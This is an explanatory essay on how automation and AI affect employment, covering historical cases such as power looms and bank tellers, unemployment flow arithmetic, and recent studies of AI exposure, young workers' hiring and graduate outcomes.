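Weaving is the classic case of automation that created jobs. Power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, but the number of factory weavers grew (Bessen 2015, *Toil and Technology*). Because each yard needed only 2 percent of the old labour, mills had to sell 50 times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers. They sold even more than that because cloth became so much cheaper.

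The growth did not last. American broadwoven cloth mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, the number in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition explains some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand*, attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. He estimated the demand elasticity for three industries at the start and end of long periods.

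| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. While the price is high, most people can't afford most uses, and each price cut makes many more of them affordable. Once everyone has clothes and curtains, a further cut hardly increases sales of cloth. By the formula above, saving 10 percent of the labour would have raised employment in cotton by about 13 percent in 1810 and lowered it by about 10 percent in 1995.

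If demand is elastic, faster progress creates more jobs because prices fall faster, contrary to the popular view that it destroys more. This effect holds only while people still do part of the work, because extra sales create no jobs once machines do all of it.

In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen calls fears about automation misplaced, since employment in automating industries has often risen. But he estimates that demand in all three industries he studied ended up almost completely inelastic, and the same technical progress that had created jobs then removed them. His estimates fit the past closely, but they come from industries that grew very large, and nobody could have worked them out from the data in advance. Bessen limits his conclusions about AI to the next 10 or 20 years, since markets that are far from saturated today may not stay that way.

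How much demand for bookkeeping grows when the price falls depends on how many people want accounts they can't now afford. Most established firms already have their books done and won't buy a second set because it is cheaper. Very small businesses that make do with a shoebox of receipts might start paying for a proper service. Demand is probably more elastic for legal or medical advice, which many people go without because of the cost.

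### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Cash machines arrived in American banks in the 1970s and spread quickly from the mid-1990s. They took over the tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and taking deposits. According to Bessen's 2015 article, a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to compete for customers. The number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, and the total number of teller jobs did not fall.

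With 35 percent fewer tellers per branch and 43 percent more branches, the number of urban tellers comes to 93 percent of the original, so the new branches made up for most of the lost urban jobs but not all. Banks expanded partly because branches had become cheaper, and partly because Congress made it easier in 1994 to open branches in other states.

Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them other services.

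For years, people told the story of bank tellers to reassure workers about automation. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counted 472,000 tellers in 2018, over 10 percent more than in 2000, although by then customers could deposit a cheque with their phone. By 2025 there were 339,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a drop of 28 percent in seven years if the two counts are comparable. The Bureau expects the number to fall another 13 percent by 2035.

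Much of the fall in teller jobs seems to be recent. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that the number of tellers has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, to just over 340,000. That implies about 480,000 tellers in 2010, close to the 2018 count. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, teller jobs fell by 15 percent between 2022 and 2023 alone.

The fall in the number of bank branches explains a good part of the decline. According to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, the number rose sharply until 2010, when there were more than 90,000 branches, and then fell by roughly 20,000. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, whereas banking apps gave customers a reason not to visit them. The elasticity formula covers only the effect of cash machines. It describes how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper,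 and it has no term for a new product that takes the customers away. Bessen's model of demand also assumes that no close substitute appears or that its price changes little.

The tellers' case therefore supports both sides. For more than thirty years, automating the job's central tasks put few tellers out of work, long enough for someone hired when the first machines arrived to work until retirement. But tellers kept their jobs because banks opened new branches, and a later technology made those branches unnecessary.

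### From one industry to the whole economy

Workers who are no longer needed in one industry may find jobs in another. According to Bessen, American manufacturing lost 5 million jobs in the three decades after the personal computer arrived, but growth in other occupations made up for the loss.

Arntz and colleagues explain such changes with a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. When a machine takes over tasks, firms need fewer people to produce the same output. This is the displacement effect. The productivity effect works against it, because lower prices raise sales and leave customers with more money to spend in other industries, including ones that may not have automated. Technology also creates new tasks that need people, and demand for labour recovers as workers move into them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

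Bessen gives examples of new tasks that are similar to the old ones. Desktop publishing reduced the work for typographers and created more for graphic designers. Companies with automated phone systems employed fewer switchboard operators and more receptionists, who took over the conversations that the machines couldn't handle.

The framework does not guarantee that the gains will match the losses, so whether the balance is positive has to be measured. The invoice software that saves seven cents has a displacement effect of four minutes per invoice but almost no productivity effect, because it frees hardly any money to spend elsewhere.

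Industrial robots have affected employment differently in different places and periods. Arntz and colleagues cite a study of Germany from 1994 to 2014, in which each additional robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs but new service jobs fully made up for the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the United States between 1993 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points. Stricter protection against dismissal may have led German firms to retrain their workers, and German apprenticeships may have made retraining easier. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) compared American local areas from 2004 to 2016 and found no overall loss of employment where there were more robots. Employment there fell in the early years and rose in the later ones.

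Computers replaced more people than robots did, and they seem to have created more work. *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2016) estimates that computerisation added 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. The paper uses data on 238 regions to estimate how many routine jobs computers replaced, how many jobs came from extra sales of cheaper goods and services, and how many came from people spending their higher incomes locally, for example in restaurants.

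The 11.6 million is an upper estimate, equal to almost half the jobs Europe gained in those years. It assumes that profits and other income from capital return to local businesses as spending. If only wages do, the gain is 1.9 million. The calculation also assumes that wages do not rise as demand for workers grows, so all the extra demand can turn into jobs.

Later versions of the study allowed for how many people would take the extra work, which probably explains part of the drop in their estimates. Arntz and colleagues report figures from a 2018 version, in which computers displaced 1.64 million jobs and the net gain was 1.79 million. In the 2019 version, Gregory and colleagues still found a net gain, though it was about half as large if only wages were spent. Each revision has found a net gain, but the estimate of 11.6 million has not held up, and one to two million over eleven years is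 a safer estimate.

Most other research on earlier technologies has similar findings. *Technology and jobs* (2022) reviewed 127 studies, 75 of which looked at the net effect on employment, and concluded that technology had not reduced total employment in recent decades. Counting studies is a crude method because many cover a single industry or a group of firms, and a firm that automates and grows may be taking customers from a competitor that shrinks.

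The best argument against relying on the productivity effect also depends on who spends the gains. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) starts from the fact that a worker who loses her job spends less. Suppose ten local firms each replace one clerk with software, which saves each firm $5,000 a year. Each clerk cuts her spending by $20,000, spread evenly over the ten firms. A single firm that replaces its clerk loses only $2,000 of sales, so it goes ahead. When all ten do it, each firm loses $20,000 of sales for a saving of $5,000. A firm that kept its clerk would still lose sales because the other nine clerks spend less.

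The example leaves out the people who gain. The money the firms used to pay the clerks now goes to the software company and the firms' owners, and if they spend it, other businesses sell more. Total demand falls only if they save more of it than the clerks did. Spending may also move from the clerks' town to where the software company has its offices. Still, the fall in demand becomes more serious as a larger share of income goes to owners, as the difference between 11.6 and 1.9 million also suggests.

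Hiring during the early years of a technology is weak evidence about its later effect. Arntz and colleagues describe a simulation, based on German firms' investment plans, in which new equipment raised employment by 1.8 percent between 2016 and 2021. The increase came from the newest digital systems, because firms needed more people to introduce them than the systems replaced. Older generations of equipment replaced more people than they required. Arntz and colleagues expect the newest systems' effect on employment to change as they mature.

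### The flow of people through unemployment

People can spend a lot of time out of work even when automation creates more jobs than it removes. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, most economic models of automation compare the economy before a change with the economy after everyone has adjusted to it. They leave out the months in between, when people search for work, lack the skills employers want or hold out for their old wage.

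Unemployment depends on how fast people enter it and how fast they leave. The separation rate, s, is the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs in a month and become unemployed. The job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. Unemployment is steady when the numbers entering and leaving are equal, and the rate is then

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

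Suppose 1.2 percent of employed people become unemployed each month (s) and 28 percent of unemployed people find work (f). The unemployment rate then settles at s / (s + f), which is 1.2 / 29.2, or 4.1 percent. In a labour force of 100,000, that means 4,110 people without a job and 95,890 with one, with about 1,150 people moving in each direction every month.

Automation adds to s, the share of jobs that people lose or leave each month. If machines displace 47 percent of jobs evenly over 20 years, they displace about 0.2 percent of jobs a month, on top of the usual 1.2 percent or so. The table compares this with a smaller displacement at different speeds.

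| Jobs displaced | Separation rate | Job-finding rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 percent | 28 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 47 percent over 20 years | 1.40 percent | 28 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 10 percent over ten years | 1.28 percent | 28 percent | 4.4 percent |
| 10 percent within one year | 2.03 percent | 28 percent | 6.8 percent |
| 10 percent over ten years, with work harder to find | 1.28 percent | 22 percent | 5.5 percent |

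Displacing a tenth of jobs in one year raises unemployment about four times as much as displacing nearly half of them over 20 years. Unemployment also rises a lot when people find work more slowly. With a job-finding rate of 22 percent, it would be 5.2 percent even if machines displaced nobody. The share of jobs at risk is therefore a poor guide to unemployment unless we also know over what period the jobs will be displaced and roughly how quickly people find new work.

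How quickly unemployment falls back also depends on f. If displacement stopped after that one bad year and f stayed at 28 percent, about half of the remaining extra unemployment would disappear every two months.

But f is unlikely to stay the same when many people lose their jobs at once, because more applicants compete for each vacancy. If f fell to 22 percent in the year when machines displaced a tenth of jobs, unemployment would reach 8.5 percent. Even in the slow case, where machines displace 47 percent of jobs over 20 years, f holds only if employers somewhere in the economy create about as many jobs as the machines remove. Those jobs would have to come from the productivity and new-task effects, and the formula can't show whether they will.

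By the same formula, mass unemployment doesn't require mass layoffs. With s unchanged at 1.2 percent, unemployment would reach 10 percent, the lower end of Dario Amodei's forecast, if the job-finding rate fell to about 11 percent. There are signs of a slower rise of this kind. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, attributes the larger rise in unemployment in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022 to longer job searches, not faster job loss.

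Another simplification is that everyone has the same chance of finding work. At 28 percent a month, the average search takes about three and a half months. Americans unemployed in November 2026 had been so for over six months on average, so some people's chances must be much worse than others'. Displaced clerks may well be among those with worse chances, because the jobs they know how to do are disappearing. If displaced workers had a 10 percent chance a month and everyone else had 28 percent, displacing a tenth of jobs over ten years would bring unemployment to 4.9 percent instead of 4.4.

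### What the unemployment rate misses

Some displaced workers stop looking for a job, so the official unemployment rate leaves them out. If machines displaced 10 percent of jobs over ten years and one in five of those displaced gave up looking, the unemployment rate would be 4.3 percent, compared with 4.4 percent if they had all kept looking. Yet after ten years, two in every hundred workers would have left the labour force. The share of the population in work is a better measure of this loss, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo used it in their study of robots. That share also falls when the population ages, so researchers usually compare places or people of the same age.

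Some people leave the labour force by claiming disability benefits. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* found that fewer people applied for them in American areas with more robots. Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, who were also the most likely to keep working. At least for robots in that period, then, unemployment was not low because many older workers had given up on working.

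Others find work that pays less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists receptionist among the occupations similar to teller, and pay varies considerably among them.

| Occupation | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | $50,670 |
| Customer service representatives | $44,770 |
| Tellers | $43,030 |
| Receptionists | $38,010 |
| Cashiers | $32,880 |

At median pay, a bookkeeping clerk who becomes a receptionist earns 25 percent less, and a teller who becomes a cashier earns 24 percent less. Both count as employed from the day they start the new job, so the unemployment rate does not reflect their lost pay.

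Arntz and colleagues cite research showing that workers at firms that automate are more likely to leave, and that they work fewer days and earn less over the following five years. In Germany, cutting-machine operators who trained just before computer-controlled machines entered the curriculum did worse only if they had to change occupation. Those who stayed apparently learned the new machines on the job. But workers who left routine jobs for better-paid office or professional ones earned 14 to 16 percent more after ten years than those who stayed, though they may have been the most able to begin with.

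Two countries could lose the same amount of work to machines and have quite different unemployment rates, depending on how easily wages fall. Gregory and colleagues cite research finding that European wages respond little when demand for labour falls, so the result is mostly unemployment and people leaving the labour force. Where wages fall more easily, more people stay employed but earn less.

Firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave, as the imagined airline could with its pilots. The Bureau expects the number of tellers to fall by about 4,500 a year, but it also expects 26,800 openings a year as tellers change occupation, retire or leave work for other reasons. Banks could make the whole cut this way, without any dismissals adding to s. The people who lose out are those who would have got the jobs, many of them young. This raises the unemployment rate only if they keep looking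 and take longer to find other work. If they stay in education or give up looking, they aren't counted as unemployed.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) tried to separate the effects of reduced hiring and layoffs in a simulated labour market where AI workers compete with people for jobs. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. About 60 percent of the lost jobs came from reduced hiring and the rest from layoffs, since firms rehired most of the people they dismissed. With an elasticity of 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points, although AI did about a third of the work in both cases. In the simplest one-industry formula, an elasticity of 1.5 would be enough for employment to grow, so these results are another reason to treat 1 as the lowest possible threshold for growth.

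Firms may already be hiring less. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compared job advertisements at firms more and less exposed to AI agents, around the release of a new AI product in September 2025. Advertisements grew more slowly at the more exposed firms. For a typical difference in exposure, the gap was about 1.6 percent for sales and office jobs, 1.2 percent for managers and professionals, and 0.6 percent for construction, maintenance and farm jobs. AI agents can do very little construction work, so some of the gap probably reflects other differences between the firms, or general caution about hiring while managers wait to see what the technology can do.

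## What happened to employment in jobs rated as exposed

Frey and Osborne published their scores thirteen years ago, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists can now check what happened to the jobs that researchers rated as at risk or exposed. On the whole, the number of those jobs has grown. However, firms are hiring fewer young people starting out in exposed occupations, and economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI.

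### The record of the 2013 projections

In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), the OECD economists Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez checked the older kind of score against employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment rose in every country, and it rose more in countries where the average risk had been higher in 2012. It grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones.

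The risk scores predicted slower job growth. If the high-risk and low-risk groups had each started with 1,000 jobs, they would have had 1,060 and 1,180 after seven years, leaving the high-risk group 10 percent smaller. If the gap kept widening at that pace, it would reach about 26 percent after twenty years. Automation may explain only part of the gap, because ageing populations need more nurses and doctors, whose work scores low for risk. The slower growth also did little visible harm to people with the least education, who hold many of the high-risk jobs. The number of these people fell about as fast as employers' demand for them, so their chances of being in work did not worsen compared with other people's.

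The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 136 million jobs in the United States in 2013 and about 156 million in 2023, while unemployment fell from 7.4 to 3.6 percent. Results for individual occupations were mixed. Frey and Osborne expected most transport workers to be in the first wave of automation and scored heavy truck drivers' risk of automation at 79 percent, yet the number of those drivers rose from about 1.6 million to about 2 million in the decade after 2013. Employment of bank tellers, whom they scored at 98 percent, has fallen by more than a quarter since 2018.

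These figures don't settle whether the forecast of "a decade or two" was right. Frey and Osborne said the number of years was unspecified, and even a twenty-year deadline would not pass until 2033. They were also writing about what machines could do. If a truck can drive itself but the haulage firm keeps its drivers, they were right about the technology, but employment figures won't show it.

Total employment is a particularly poor test. In 2013 the United States was still recovering from the 2008 recession, so unemployment would probably have fallen regardless of automation. Even if automation had been eliminating jobs fast enough to remove 47 percent of them in twenty years, the unemployment rate would have been only about 0.6 percentage points higher, as long as people kept finding new work at the usual speed.

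The average high-risk occupation was growing up to 2019. This counts against the many headlines that took the study to mean nearly half of all jobs would disappear within ten or twenty years, because those occupations should have been shrinking fast by then.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for a fixed group of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors, and compared employment in November 2022 with employment in June 2026.

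| Workers | Occupations | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | All | +6 percent |
| All ages | Most exposed fifth | +4 percent |
| 35 to 49 | Two most exposed fifths | about +10 percent |
| 22 to 25 | All | −2 percent |
| 22 to 25 | Three least exposed fifths | +10 percent |
| 22 to 25 | Two most exposed fifths | −11 percent |

AI has not caused widespread job losses at these firms. Employment grew even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, only slightly more slowly than in the rest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total.

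Employment of these young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. For every 100 such jobs in 2022 there are now 89, and there would be 110 if employment had kept pace. The shortfall is 21 jobs, or 19 percent of 110. About half of it comes from jobs that disappeared and half from growth that exposed occupations missed, so the figure does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job.

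Since 2022, young workers have quit or been dismissed at a lower rate than before, and that rate has fallen at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. The gap in young workers' employment between the two groups comes from hiring. If an accounts office that used to take on two trainees a year now takes on one, it will have fewer young clerks within a few years, even if it dismisses nobody.

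The gap has also kept growing. By the same measure it was 15 percent in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's index to compare handing tasks over to AI with working on them with its help. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew much less in occupations where users more often handed tasks over. Where such use was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations, employment was about 10 percent lower for this age group, 4 percent lower for people aged 26 to 30 and about 1 percent lower for those over 40. Working with AI was not associated with lower employment, and among people in their forties it was associated with slightly higher employment.

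Their tentative explanation is that AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and teach, but bad at what people learn on the job. A newly qualified bookkeeper mostly has the first kind, while an older colleague also remembers which supplier tends to bill twice. This explanation fits the theories about apprenticeship and the bundling of tasks and, unlike most rival explanations, explains why age matters so much. But the distinction depends on how Claude sorted its users' conversations.

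Base pay has hardly changed for young workers or in exposed occupations. But base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs, so firms could be cutting those without the cuts appearing in these records.

### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from the rest in many ways, and several of those differences also affected employment after 2022.

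The pandemic explains part of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, when people who could work from home kept their jobs, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, up to November 2022, reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came afterwards, so a return to normal doesn't explain the whole fall.

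The timing supports the AI explanation less than it seems to. The decline was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or roughly five and a half points a year, and 17 points between then and June 2026, or a little under five a year. By this rough arithmetic, it did not speed up after ChatGPT came out. Something else may have caused the earlier part and AI the later part, but a single cause that began before ChatGPT would produce much the same trend.

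Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, since firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at about 18 percent. Exposed occupations are less sensitive on average, since construction and similar work reacts most. The study's measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the rate rises affected office work.

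Controlling for remote work gives a similar result in the payroll data, narrowing the gap only to about 15 percent. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could in the payroll data and still found a link with AI. They suspect the different data sources explain the different results.

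The result weakens most when the comparison is limited to occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The gap then falls from 18 to 9 percent. In a second sample of firms, the gap falls from 19 to 6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Which figures are better depends on why graduates' prospects got worse. If the reasons were separate from AI, such as two years of disrupted teaching, the lower figures, which allow for education, are closer to AI's effect. But AI may be taking over the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect and the higher figures are better. The evidence from jobs that few graduates do, including many clerical jobs, leans towards AI as the cause. Among these jobs, the most exposed occupations shrank and the least exposed grew, and the split was visible for workers up to the age of 30.

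The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, it was about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

| Industries | Gap in payroll data | Gap in the household survey |
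|---|---|---|
| All | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources match closely for the industries that employ most office professionals but differ for schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in others. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Until someone explains the rest, the 19 percent figure reasonably describes large private employers but is probably too high for the whole economy.

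### What government records add

Census Bureau researchers have used official records that match workers to employers, which avoids depending on one payroll company. These records list industries instead of occupations, so Lee Tucker, in *You're (not) Hired* (2026), ranked industries within each state by exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24. Employment of these workers fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and held steady in less exposed industries. The cause was less hiring, as in the payroll study.

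The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but mainly because it is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed, and employment had shrunk. An employer that hires 30 young people a year for a staff of 100, and later 26 for a staff of 88, has about the same hiring rate but hires four fewer people a year.

Tucker tested the interest-rate explanation differently, by estimating how industries have reacted to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Such changes could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025. Tucker also found signs that trends were already shifting around the pandemic, so some of the remaining decline may date back to then.

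Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is odd because hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around it by then. Managers may have hired less because they expected AI to do more of the work soon, or the technology industry's slump may have come at the same time. Neither would be displacement in the usual sense, since AI had not yet taken over the tasks.

A second Census study, *Graduating into Disruption* (Tucker et al., 2026), linked college records to records of employment and pay. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, explains that the researchers rated each subject by the jobs its past graduates entered and the tasks AI could do in those jobs, then sorted the subjects into ten groups. They followed graduates into whatever work they found, including those a study of software jobs would miss, such as a computing graduate who now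 works in a café.

After ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most exposed tenth were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13 percent. According to Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, about half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within the same industries and half from moves into worse-paid ones, such as restaurants and shops. The 13 percent fall is about what economists would expect for people who graduate into a severe recession, although there was no such recession.

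The gaps narrow as graduates gain experience, but they had not closed by the end of the study. More graduates switch jobs than before, so some seem to take a poor first job and move up later. Hill also points out that earnings in the most exposed group had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release. The payroll data have the same problem.

Students have started to react, with undergraduate enrolment in computer science falling by 8.4 percent in the year to spring 2026. In a few years, this will make the employment figures harder to interpret, because the number of young programmers will fall partly for lack of applicants. Those who do apply should face less competition.

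These findings come from the United States, but SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs there and in Britain.

### Longer searches for work

Fewer hires can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs, because people take longer to find work. Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, showed in November 2026 that this explains why unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The difference is especially large among young workers.

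*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a Richmond Fed study, tries to measure how much of the national slowdown in job finding is due to AI. It divides people by how firmly they are attached to the labour market. About 55 percent of the population are almost always employed, and 14 percent want steady work but lose it more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the steadily employed and by only 2 points for those who lose work more often. In the recession that began in 2007, the falls were 19 and 10 points. The recent slowdown is unusual in how much harder it has hit the steadily employed.

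Among the steadily employed, the decline has been largest for people in exposed occupations. Before 2023, job-finding rates in more and less exposed occupations moved together, except for a brief gap in the early 2000s when personal computers were spreading.

But these people are a small share of the unemployed. In their next paper, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso split the decline since July 2023 by group. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of it, and steadily employed people in highly exposed occupations account for at most a third. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI explains a minority of the decline and that weak demand for workers in general explains more.

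Unemployment was 3.5 percent in July 2023 and 4.0 percent in November 2026. If AI were responsible for a third of that rise, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points. This rough estimate assumes that the exposed group's whole decline is due to AI and that the shares haven't changed since March 2026, the study's last month. An effect this small would not be visible in the monthly figures, but it could still be serious for an unemployed financial analyst.

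Slow job finding is not always evidence of an AI effect. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that, in most age and education groups, people out of work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. College graduates are still less likely than others to be among them, though their advantage is shrinking. According to Business Journal Daily, Kaymak's earlier research shows that graduates' lead over high-school leavers in finding work began to change around 2000, more than twenty years before ChatGPT.

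### Studies that find no rise in unemployment

Other economists have looked for an increase in graduate unemployment and not found one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, thought the summer of 2026 might be the first in which firms used AI widely enough to affect new graduates. They used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree and no further study.

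Unemployment among recent graduates is always nearly two points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work. Compared with the same months of earlier years, the rate did not jump in June, July and August 2026. It also did not rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or for young people without a degree. Including graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out, raised the rate by almost two points every year, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

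Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against the sudden collapse that some business leaders had predicted for that summer. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried about the highest graduate unemployment in years. The result is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had been making things a little worse since 2023, those years would already include much of the damage.

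The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks AI's effect on the labour market. In its October 14, 2026 update, it found no clear link between AI use and employment for workers in general, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. It thinks AI is unlikely to be the cause, since those without degrees work in much less exposed occupations. This is evidence against AI as the only cause. But young people without degrees also apply for jobs as receptionists, clerks and customer service agents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap between more and less exposed jobs in this part of the labor market too.

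In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) work with the state's employment department to sort new claims for unemployment benefits each month by how exposed the person's previous occupation was. Through May 2026, they found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers, and those workers' share of all claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic.

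Unemployment claims have risen since late 2022 among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology and professional services. One would expect AI to affect these groups first, but they are also where technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, so the pattern doesn't show which of the two explains the rise.

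The later figures show no sign of rapid worsening. In the September 2026 update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed workers fell by 4 percent, to about 49,900, when the researchers rated occupations by what AI could do, and by 9 percent, to about 65,300, when they rated them by what people use AI for.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

According to Lichtenberg's article in Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month. If 1.2 percent of America's roughly 160 million workers become unemployed each month, as in the earlier example, that is about 1.9 million people, and layoffs blamed on AI account for about one in 400 of them. Even if none of the 208,000 had found work again, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

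The count could be too high, because a company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, has called AI a convenient excuse for cuts that firms wanted to make anyway. The count could also be too low, because firms don't announce the people they never hired, and most of the evidence above suggests that the effect is on hiring.

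Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. AI may therefore have created more jobs than companies say it has eliminated. But the data-centre jobs are for electricians and builders, while Goldman sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Few graphic designers will retrain as electricians, and the construction jobs will end when the boom does.

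### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Payroll studies count jobs in an occupation, while household surveys count people without work. A graduate who can't get a job in an exposed occupation can still find work in another one, and so not be unemployed.

Suppose a college turns out 1,000 computing graduates a year, and firms cut their hiring for exposed jobs by about 19 percent.

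| What graduates do | Earlier class | Later class |
|---|---|---|
| Work in their own field | 700 | 570 |
| Work in shops, cafés and other jobs | 200 | 300 |
| Study further or don't look for work | 50 | 70 |
| Look for work without finding it | 50 | 60 |

An economist with payroll records sees a large drop in the number of young programmers. Unemployment among the same people rises only from 5.3 to 6.5 percent, because most of those who don't get programming jobs find other work. In a survey of 1,000 people from each class, chance alone could produce a two-point difference, so a careful statistician would report no significant increase, and this would not contradict the payroll records. The loss shows up mainly in pay, which is why the Census study of graduates is so useful.

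In January 2026, Dallas Fed economists reported that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen mainly because fewer people were going straight into a job from outside the workforce, as new graduates often do. Layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed mattered less. Graduates who go straight into a job are never counted as unemployed, so a drop in these hires need not show up in the unemployment figures. The economists concluded that AI had only slightly affected the national unemployment rate. A later Dallas Fed article, Smith (2026), *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, reports evidence that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

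The Dallas Fed's result doesn't fit perfectly with the Cleveland and Richmond studies, in which the main problem is that unemployed people find jobs more slowly. In the Richmond study, Borovičková and Macaluso found that job-finding rates fell only modestly for new entrants, and more for people who had lost or left a job. Age explains some of the difference, because the Dallas Fed's result is about young workers, while the Richmond study covers workers of all ages, many with long careers behind them. In the Richmond data, new entrants also have to be unemployed and looking for work, so graduates who take a café job at once are left out.

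Each source also leaves out people who matter to the question.

| Evidence | People or effects it leaves out |
|---|---|
| ADP payroll records | Those who found similar work at firms outside the sample, such as start-ups |
| Census records of employers | Differences between occupations in the same industry |
| Household surveys | Graduates who took a worse job; small groups are hard to measure |
| California benefit claims | Most people who have never had a job, since benefits depend on past earnings |
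| Companies' announcements | Posts that firms left unfilled |

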